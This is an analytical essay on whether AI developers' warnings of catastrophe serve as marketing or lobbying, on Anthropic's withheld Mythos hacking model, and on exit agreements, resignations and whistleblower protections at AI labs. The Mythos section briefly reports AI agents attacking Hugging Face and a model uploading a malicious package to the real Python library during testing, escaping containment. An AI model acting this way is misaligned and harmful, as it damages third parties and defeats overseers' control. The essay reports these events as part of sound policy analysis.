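The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply a similar argument to AI in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They say that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world both believe, without good evidence, that machine intelligence is coming, and that warnings about superintelligence help to sell chatbots.

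Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, writes in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to "gin up investor interest", on the theory that anything that can destroy the world must be worth a lot. He says he has also seen people give a mild warning, enjoy the attention, become more alarmist and then feel bound to stay consistent. He admits that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about particular policies.

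Warnings about AI danger could work as a sales pitch even if everyone giving them is sincere. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who doubts that AGI is coming, went to conferences on its dangers and met "well-meaning experts". Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argues that their talk of machines that scheme and plan makes brittle software sound capable, and that people may then trust it with work it can't do.

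### Do the warnings follow the money?

If companies warn about AI danger to raise money, we would expect the warnings to come when they need money. June 2026 seems to fit that pattern. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that within two weeks both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

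But Anthropic has raised money so often that almost any warning would fall close in time to a deal. The table lists five of its best-known recent warnings, each with the deal closest to it in date.

| Warning | Nearest financing event | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's essay on AI's dangers, January 26, 2026 | $30 billion funding round, February 12 | 17 days |
| Decision to withhold the Mythos model, April 7 | New investment by Amazon, April 20 | 13 days |
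| Paper on AI that builds AI, early June | Confidential filing to go public, June 1 | A few days |
| Amodei's first call for a slowdown, September 12 | Publication of the prospectus, October 26 | 44 days |
| Amodei's second call for a slowdown, November 30 | First day of trading, November 19 | 11 days |

Four of the five warnings came within 30 days of a financing event. But Anthropic also raised large sums in September and November 2025 and in May 2026. Counting those, about 70 percent of all days between September 2025 and November 2026 were within 30 days of a financing event. If Anthropic had chosen the dates of its warnings at random, at least four of the five would have fallen that close slightly more than half the time, so the timing is very weak evidence about motive.

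Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the January essay as a warning of "real danger" to civilization, while Quartz said the essay also read as "a positioning statement".

The September essay had the widest gap but still drew plenty of suspicion, because investors expected Anthropic to go public within weeks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic was also telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A slowdown that bound everyone could help Anthropic keep its lead and save money. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

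Share prices test this more directly than dates do. If warnings please investors, AI shares should rise when executives issue them. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that AI shares fell on the Monday after Amodei's September essay because investors feared a slowdown would hurt the whole industry. Anthropic wasn't yet listed, so the fall doesn't show what investors thought of Anthropic itself.

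ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on November 30, the day Amodei announced a six-week training delay. More than half of that gain came within about 20 minutes of the market opening, when the shares were already up 8.85 percent. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) attributed this early rise to rumors of strong revenue. The announcement may have contributed to the rest by making Anthropic sound careful, or investors may have kept buying on the rumors.

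Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that the companies' calls for a slowdown would worry investors. Randall quotes him as saying that investors would worry only if the companies stopped training models, stopped buying computing power and called off their listings, and "that's not what they're saying". Anthropic had made $517 billion of computing commitments in the 11 months to August.

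*Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports both the call for restraint and OpenAI's decision to delay its stock market listing. A company that warned of danger only to sell shares would be unlikely to delay selling them, but OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic and may have had commercial reasons to wait.

### Who warns and who reassures

The journalist Garrison Lovely made a different objection to the hype thesis in 2024. He found that most technology executives played down the danger of extinction, though they should be eager to talk about it if such talk helps their companies. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Lovely found that only Elon Musk, among the current heads of the largest technology companies, had explicitly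 said AI could end humanity.

| Speaker | Position at the time | What they said about the odds of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 10 to 25 percent (2023); 25 percent (2025) |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | 10 to 20 percent (2024) |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | No figure, but more than zero and probably not negligible (2025) |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" (2023) |
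| Mark Zuckerberg | Head of Facebook, now Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Jensen Huang | Head of Nvidia, which makes AI chips | Has never worried about it (2023) |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Had left Google | 10 to 20 percent within 30 years (2024) |
| Yoshua Bengio | University professor | About 20 percent (2023) |

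These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some speakers meant extinction and others meant any outcome that goes very badly. Still, Amodei's and Musk's estimates are close to those of Hinton and Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists, who had no AI model to sell. That is some evidence that Amodei and Musk aren't inflating their estimates for profit.

Lovely's argument is strongest against the idea that the whole industry profits from fear. A defender of the hype thesis could reply that Nvidia and Meta don't need to frighten anybody because they sell chips and advertising, but that a start-up with little revenue may need a dramatic story. If so, the start-ups' leaders should have sounded most alarmed when they most needed investors. Altman did the opposite. In 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, he said AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world.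 By November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success and OpenAI was seeking ever larger sums, he had become much more cheerful.

The warnings are also much older than the products. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, the year after he co-founded DeepMind and long before it had a chatbot. These dates rule out chatbot sales as the original motive, but not fundraising. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 about building AI safely, he was seeking support from a rich man who already feared AI.

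Warnings from scientists without companies are harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that Hinton, Bengio and many other researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The executives may have signed for commercial reasons, but that doesn't explain why the professors signed.

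Fear can also harm the people who spread it. In April 2026, according to a criminal complaint, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. After Altman asked the public to tone down the debate, Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* raised the question of who had inflamed it.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle noticed in 1983 that two very different groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and they gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because they did more business when the legal shops were shut.

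Marc Andreessen applied this theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a small group of government-approved AI companies, protected from competition by start-ups and free downloadable models. The theory is about who supports a law, so it doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong about the danger.

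In October 2023 LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of massive corporate lobbying that could put AI in the hands of a few companies. Ng says companies that train large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors, including open models. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

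Safety laws can favor large developers, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, so the law would cost it about 0.03 percent of revenue. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would lose 20 percent. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as California did in its 2025 law, SB 53, which applies those duties only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A $20 million cost would be less than 4 percent of such a developer's revenue.

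If the companies that warn about AI danger want laws like these, we would expect them to campaign for them. Altman seemed to do so in May 2023, when he asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. But a month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

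California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was a stronger test. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

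SB 53, passed the next year, required less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and they may not punish whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI urged California to treat companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European arrangements instead. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so it had little to change. Requiring rivals to publish one too is good for Anthropic's business, and it may also be good policy.

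The companies also disagreed about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 that July. Fortune reported that in April 2026 the two companies were again on opposite sides of a bill, this one in Illinois, on liability for catastrophes caused by AI.

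Most of the political money known by early 2026 came from opponents of strict rules. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes state laws it considers burdensome, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. If AI companies were trying to scare governments into regulating them, they would be unlikely to spend several times as much opposing strict rules as supporting them.

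This leaves Anthropic as the only plausible bootlegger among the large developers, and its record is mixed. In June 2026 Amodei asked for rules modeled on aviation safety. Outside testers would have to check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release. In November he also called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

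In between, Anthropic privately circulated a much weaker bill, which is embarrassing for a company that presents itself as a supporter of regulation. But the bill also counts against Sacks's charge. A weak law mainly protects Anthropic from the government, whereas a company trying to shut out rivals would want a strict law that they couldn't afford to obey.

### Does extinction crowd out other worries?

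Timnit Gebru, who led an ethics team at Google until the company forced her out in 2020, argues that talk of hypothetical AI minds draws attention away from people AI companies are already harming. In 2023 she, Bender and two colleagues responded to a call for a pause in AI development by pointing to exploited workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power. *Nature* similarly wrote in an editorial that year that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

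Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues set out the reasoning more fully in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They argue that making extinction a global priority would leave less for other problems, such as surveillance and disinformation, because governments pass only so many laws a year, funding is limited, and people copy one another in deciding what deserves attention. An article in The Wire adds that companies have a motive to point to a hypothetical threat, since they give up far less that way than by fixing the harm they already cause. However, Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and it would be odd for him to complain if executives wanted the public to worry about extinction and not about surveillance.

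Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether such warnings distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

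The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms after reading about existential risk | First result | Result in the third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
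| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, no clear effect |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many effects, and the correction allows for the fact that some would look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment. All groups still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

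One explanation is that worrying about one AI risk makes people more likely to worry about others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that someone who reads that AI might escape control may also start to wonder about its effect on elections. The small rise in the first row fits this idea, though it is weak evidence.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experimental result leaves open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. People can rate both kinds of danger highly, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation can make only so many grants. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, not after years of news coverage.

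Evidence about institutions is thinner and points both ways. In the fall of 2025, California enacted SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk, and two weeks later enacted a law protecting children and other users of companion chatbots. Earlier that year, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias, but kept its work on serious security risks. A critic could say that those risks crowded out bias, but talk of extinction may have played no part in the change. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown.

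Warnings of extinction may not even hold attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and argue that these warnings have failed to produce lasting public action, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, warning of extinction would be a poor way for a company to distract the public from those subjects.

### The model Anthropic held back

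On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. About 50 organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access instead so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which customers would pay five times the price of its best public model.

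Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports. He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and then selling them a shelter. Mythos certainly got good publicity, of a kind advertising could not have bought, when governments around the world raised alarms about it and Yoshua Bengio called for urgent international cooperation.

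Skeptics have long cited an earlier false alarm. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was still a research leader, withheld the full version of a language model called GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. The company released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards.

Outside testing suggests that Mythos wasn't another GPT-2, because testers found it unusually capable at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos solved 73 percent of its expert-level hacking tasks. Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would get into a well-protected company.

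Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an early version to find 271 flaws that it then fixed in a single release. Mozilla had no obvious reason to invent flaws in its own product.

The security company AISLE was more skeptical. It gave much smaller and cheaper models the code containing some of Anthropic's best examples of flaws Mythos had found, and many of the models spotted the same flaws. That suggests Mythos was less unusual than the publicity implied. However, AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, and finding it is a large part of the work when a program has millions of lines.

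The promised repairs have also been slow. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a review by the security firm VulnCheck had criticized Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed and reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix. The list can't include every repair, though, because Mozilla alone had made more than 217.

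VulnCheck's count weakens Anthropic's claim that early access would make software safer, but it doesn't show that the danger was invented. The count alone doesn't show whether most of the 4,866 flaws are real and serious. If they are, the danger has grown, because AI now finds such flaws much faster than people can fix them. If most are trivial or mistaken, Anthropic has oversold what its models can do.

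Later events made the hacking ability hard to dismiss. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). These incidents also show a limit of Anthropic's approach in April, since a developer can keep a dangerous model from the public and still fail to contain it during testing.

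In the same month that Altman accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, his own company, OpenAI, similarly restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a cybersecurity version of its model, to vetted defenders. OpenAI may have been copying a successful marketing tactic, or it may have come to share Anthropic's concern, or both.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos was broadly right, and it also helped the business. The company used the model to seek business from some of the world's largest software buyers, and Amodei cited it in June as proof that AI now mattered to national security. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. Mythos doesn't explain all of that increase, because annual revenue rose about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and July, faster than the valuation.

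### What survives of the hype thesis

The claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products is the weakest. It doesn't explain why Bengio agrees with them, why Zuckerberg and Huang didn't use the same sales pitch, or why Mythos did well in the British government's tests. But those tests concerned hacking, so they don't show that AI will escape human control or kill everyone. A company could use the real danger of hacking to make these other dangers sound more certain than they are.

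Vinsel's and Salvaggio's version is more plausible. People who hear that a model is dangerously clever may well trust it with too much, whatever the speaker intended. Nobody seems to have measured this effect well, though Hoes and Gilardi's method would suit it. Researchers could show people real warnings from AI companies, then ask how much they would pay for a model or whether they would let it handle their taxes.

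The claim that AI developers warn of danger to win rules that favor them doesn't fit OpenAI, Google and Meta, which resisted the main binding rules that California proposed in 2024. It could still be true of Anthropic, particularly when it supports rules it already follows or a general slowdown while it is ahead. In experiments so far, the warnings have not distracted individual readers from AI's present harms, but they could still distract governments and funders.

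Warnings can be both true and profitable, as flood insurers' warnings often are. Anthropic's commercial interest in Mythos was a good reason to want outside tests, but it mattered much less once the British institute had run them. No one can yet test Amodei's 25 percent estimate in a similar way.

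## What keeps employees from speaking, and what do those who leave say?

A company's staff know the most about how well its safety measures work, but the public hears from few of them. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees doubt that its safety measures will hold. If one in ten of the confident employees talks about safety in public but only one in fifty of the doubters does, the public hears from 70 confident employees and 6 doubters. Doubters are then about 8 percent of those who speak publicly, though they make up 30 percent of the staff.

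Publicity partly makes up for this, because an insider's warning reaches more people than a reassurance does. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation thread drew 169 million views in five days. The view count doesn't show how many of his colleagues agreed with him.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI made departing employees sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. They couldn't tell anyone the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Companies more often offer something extra for such a promise, and a California employment lawyer called OpenAI's threat "egregious and unusual".

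Piper's next article for Vox drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. OpenAI's rules gave departing employees 60 days to sign their exit papers, but in two cases the company sent papers that expired after seven. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and warned instead that he might not be allowed to sell them. Because OpenAI was private, staff could usually sell shares only at events it arranged. The company could therefore make his shares nearly useless to him and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's shares away.

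Sam Altman apologized the day after the first article and said he hadn't known about the provision. But his signature was on company documents from April 2023 that allowed OpenAI to cancel shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. His signature was on a separation letter that stated the provision plainly. Executives sign many things they haven't read closely, so the signatures don't prove that either man lied.

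Within a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped the clause from its exit papers and promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares. It also released most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company, except where it had made the same promise to them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It was vaguer about share sales, telling Vox only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it didn't expect this to change.

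Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign, which put about $2 million of his shares at risk. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some of his friends had signed on their last day without reading the papers. He imagined that others had decided OpenAI would never dare to sue, so they could sign and still criticize it later. Kokotajlo himself was frightened throughout, especially of breaking the law by accident.

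Kokotajlo also said that refusing to sign was easier because he expected superintelligence to transform the world by about 2030, so extra money mattered less to him. An employee who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and expects to need a pension has much more reason to sign. Agreements like OpenAI's may therefore silence moderate doubters most and leave the public hearing mainly from people who are confident or very alarmed.

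The secrecy also made praise from former employees hard to interpret. When Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024, he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". His co-leader on the superalignment team, Jan Leike, at first wrote only "I resigned". Readers could not tell whether Sutskever was satisfied or bound by an agreement. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The memo was about how Altman treated his executives, so Sutskever may still have meant what he wrote about AGI.

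### Secrets, shares and future jobs

Companies other than OpenAI have also used such clauses. In July 2024 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained them, and said the company would not enforce them. That October Anthropic promised not to use them to stop people from raising safety concerns. Meta enforced one in March 2025, when it persuaded an arbitrator to bar a former Facebook executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company.

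Confidentiality agreements are more common than non-disparagement agreements and easier to justify, since a developer has to protect its models from thieves and competitors. Staff usually sign them on joining and remain bound after they leave. Kokotajlo never signed OpenAI's exit papers, but he still couldn't reveal its secrets. Confidentiality also stops a company's defenders from publishing evidence, but the company is more likely to give them permission than to give it to a critic.

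Published research has gaps too. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish papers, including some that made its Gemini models look worse than rival models.

Unsold shares give people another reason to keep quiet, but Andrew Ho spoke anyway. He left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he couldn't sell until some time after the company went public. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that the shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Within a day of leaving, he called the leading AI developers overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell what they could. He suspected that most people still at OpenAI didn't dwell on such questions.

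Few companies hire frontier researchers, so someone might also keep quiet to protect future job prospects. Leike publicly criticized OpenAI anyway, and joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. Criticizing a former employer may even help someone get a job at its rival, but not someone who thinks all the developers are reckless.

The fear of losing a current job is harder to assess. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost no one could prove that the firing was retaliation. Staff who see a case like this may keep quiet even if OpenAI's account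 is true.

### A right to warn

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding or punishing criticism about risk, to welcome open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies had a right to protect trade secrets.

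All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while working for a frontier developer, and he said he had no particular complaint about his current or former employer.

The release was a rough test of how much criticism the agreements had held back. If they had held back a great deal, many specific accusations should have followed. But Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. Either former employees knew of few scandals, or their confidentiality agreements still kept them from describing what they knew.

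### What those who left have said

In August 2024, Kokotajlo said that nearly half the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left within months, reducing the group from about 30 people to 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought people were giving up individually.

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. That June two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of complaints about the company's leaders and safety culture. According to Nolan (2025), the groups drew on media coverage, legal documents and insider accounts, so some of the collection repeats testimony that was already public.

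Headlines about people quitting over safety cover very different worries. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying the world was in peril. *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns* reports that he blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only AI, and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, mainly because she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Neither departure is much evidence about whether people can control AGI.

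Coxon's warning was more direct, but he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing ahead. He urged other staff to rethink their work, and he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

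Some people who leave defend their former employers. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, and said OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Calvin French-Owen left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year and wrote that more people there worked on safety than outsiders might think. He added that they mostly worked on practical dangers, such as abuse and self-harm, and published too little. His account partly agrees with that of critics, who say OpenAI neglected the more distant dangers of superintelligence.

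### Why people who agree with the warnings stay

Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon's thread that Coxon was right, and stayed at Anthropic. Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low and worried mainly about future ones that could improve themselves, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Someone who holds that view can reasonably stay to work on the problem before those models arrive. If every worried researcher left, the company would probably keep training models, with less safety work and fewer internal objections.

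The same argument is convenient for anyone whose shares haven't vested. Employees could test whether it is more than an excuse by writing down what would make them resign and giving the list to someone outside the company. An employee who stayed after several of those things had happened would find it harder to claim to be restraining the company.

Anthropic's founders had faced this choice. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a part. The seven founders then built a competitor. Coxon joined it for its reputation for safety and left because he thought it was racing.

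### What the departures prove

The number of resignations is a poor guide to how many employees have doubts. Five resignations could come from a company where 100 people are alarmed and 5 percent of them quit over it, or from one where only ten are alarmed and half of them quit.

Employees who leave also disagree with one another. Coxon and Ho, who had both worked at OpenAI, resigned less than six weeks apart. Coxon thinks the developers are racing towards AI that improves itself, while Ho doubts that models are good enough at choosing experiments to improve themselves soon. Both now do work that fits their beliefs. Coxon campaigns for a slowdown, and Ho founded a company that sells developers training data for the kinds of judgement he says models lack.

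Former employees are more useful as witnesses to what happened inside a company, because other people can sometimes check their claims.

| Claim by a former employee | Other evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Leike, 2024: his team struggled to get computing power | About half a dozen people told Fortune the same |
| Kokotajlo, 2024: some staff believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing | Microsoft denied it, then admitted that Bing had run small tests before a joint safety board reviewed them |
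| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024: OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies | The New York Times reported that a hacker had read internal messages in 2023; OpenAI disputed his account of its security |
| Todor Markov, 2025: Altman lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements | Altman had signed documents with similar terms, but may not have read them closely |
| Coxon, 2026: the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Hubinger agreed, and other colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate" |
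| Coxon, 2026: in the most aggressive scenarios, AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Not yet known |

None of these claims has clearly turned out to be false, and outsiders have confirmed the main point of several. Microsoft's reversal is especially informative because readers might at first have believed the company over a man reporting what "some employees believed". Markov made his claim in a sworn declaration, but Fortune (2025) noted that he worked for Anthropic by then.

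However, these claims are well known, and journalists may be more likely to follow up claims they can confirm. Being right about past events is also weak evidence that someone's forecasts are right. Leike could know how many chips his team had, but nobody at Anthropic can observe whether AI will escape control in 2027.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report crimes or other violations. Much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law, so these laws don't cover many of their warnings.

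Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But late amendments narrowed the group the law protects, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. It now covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The law probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, who trained models, and it doesn't protect posts on social media. It wouldn't have helped the OpenAI executive much either, because it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

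A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that it would cover contractors as well as current and former employees, and that they would need only to act in good faith, not prove that anyone had broken the law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to take these rights away, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*. The bill doesn't protect people who go to the press, but AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add that protection for cases where other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

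The bill went to a Senate committee the day Grassley introduced it and had not moved by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected in Congress yet. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

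The European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act in November 2025, and EU law has protected people who report such breaches since August 2026. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger could be a breach. But these protections would probably do little for a researcher employed in San Francisco.

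Kokotajlo thinks making it legal to warn the government would persuade some employees to speak, even without protection from retaliation, because many are afraid of breaking the law.

Staff have already used older laws. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged people from going to regulators, The Washington Post reported. No retaliation case under SB 53 appears to be public yet. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of reports from protected employees, which should show whether anyone is using the law.

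## Do the critics have stakes too, and how much should a motive count?

Nearly everyone who comments regularly on AI safety gains something if one side wins the argument. Todor Markov was working for Anthropic when he accused Sam Altman of lying to OpenAI's staff, and Jacob Coxon still held shares in OpenAI when he criticized Anthropic. Anyone who discounts developers' claims because of their shares should therefore examine the critics' interests just as closely.

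### People whose job is to worry

The usual example of a critic with a stake is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2024 it paid its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, $599,970 and its president, Nate Soares, $236,614, according to its yearly tax filing, *Form 990* (2025). If the two men decided that AI was safe, MIRI would have little reason to exist. In one respect their position is worse than Dario Amodei's, since an Anthropic founder would still have about $280 million from the shares he sold even if his remaining shares became worthless.

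Defenders of safety researchers usually reply that the researchers could earn more by building AI. OpenAI's stock pay alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which is 2.5 times Yudkowsky's salary and more than six times Soares's. Soares used to be an engineer at Google and could probably go back to industry. The reply is weaker for Yudkowsky, who has spent his career on theory and writing, and it hardly applies to campaigners or ethicists. It also explains only why people entered the field, and someone who gave up a fortune because they thought AI was dangerous might find it especially painful to learn that it wasn't.

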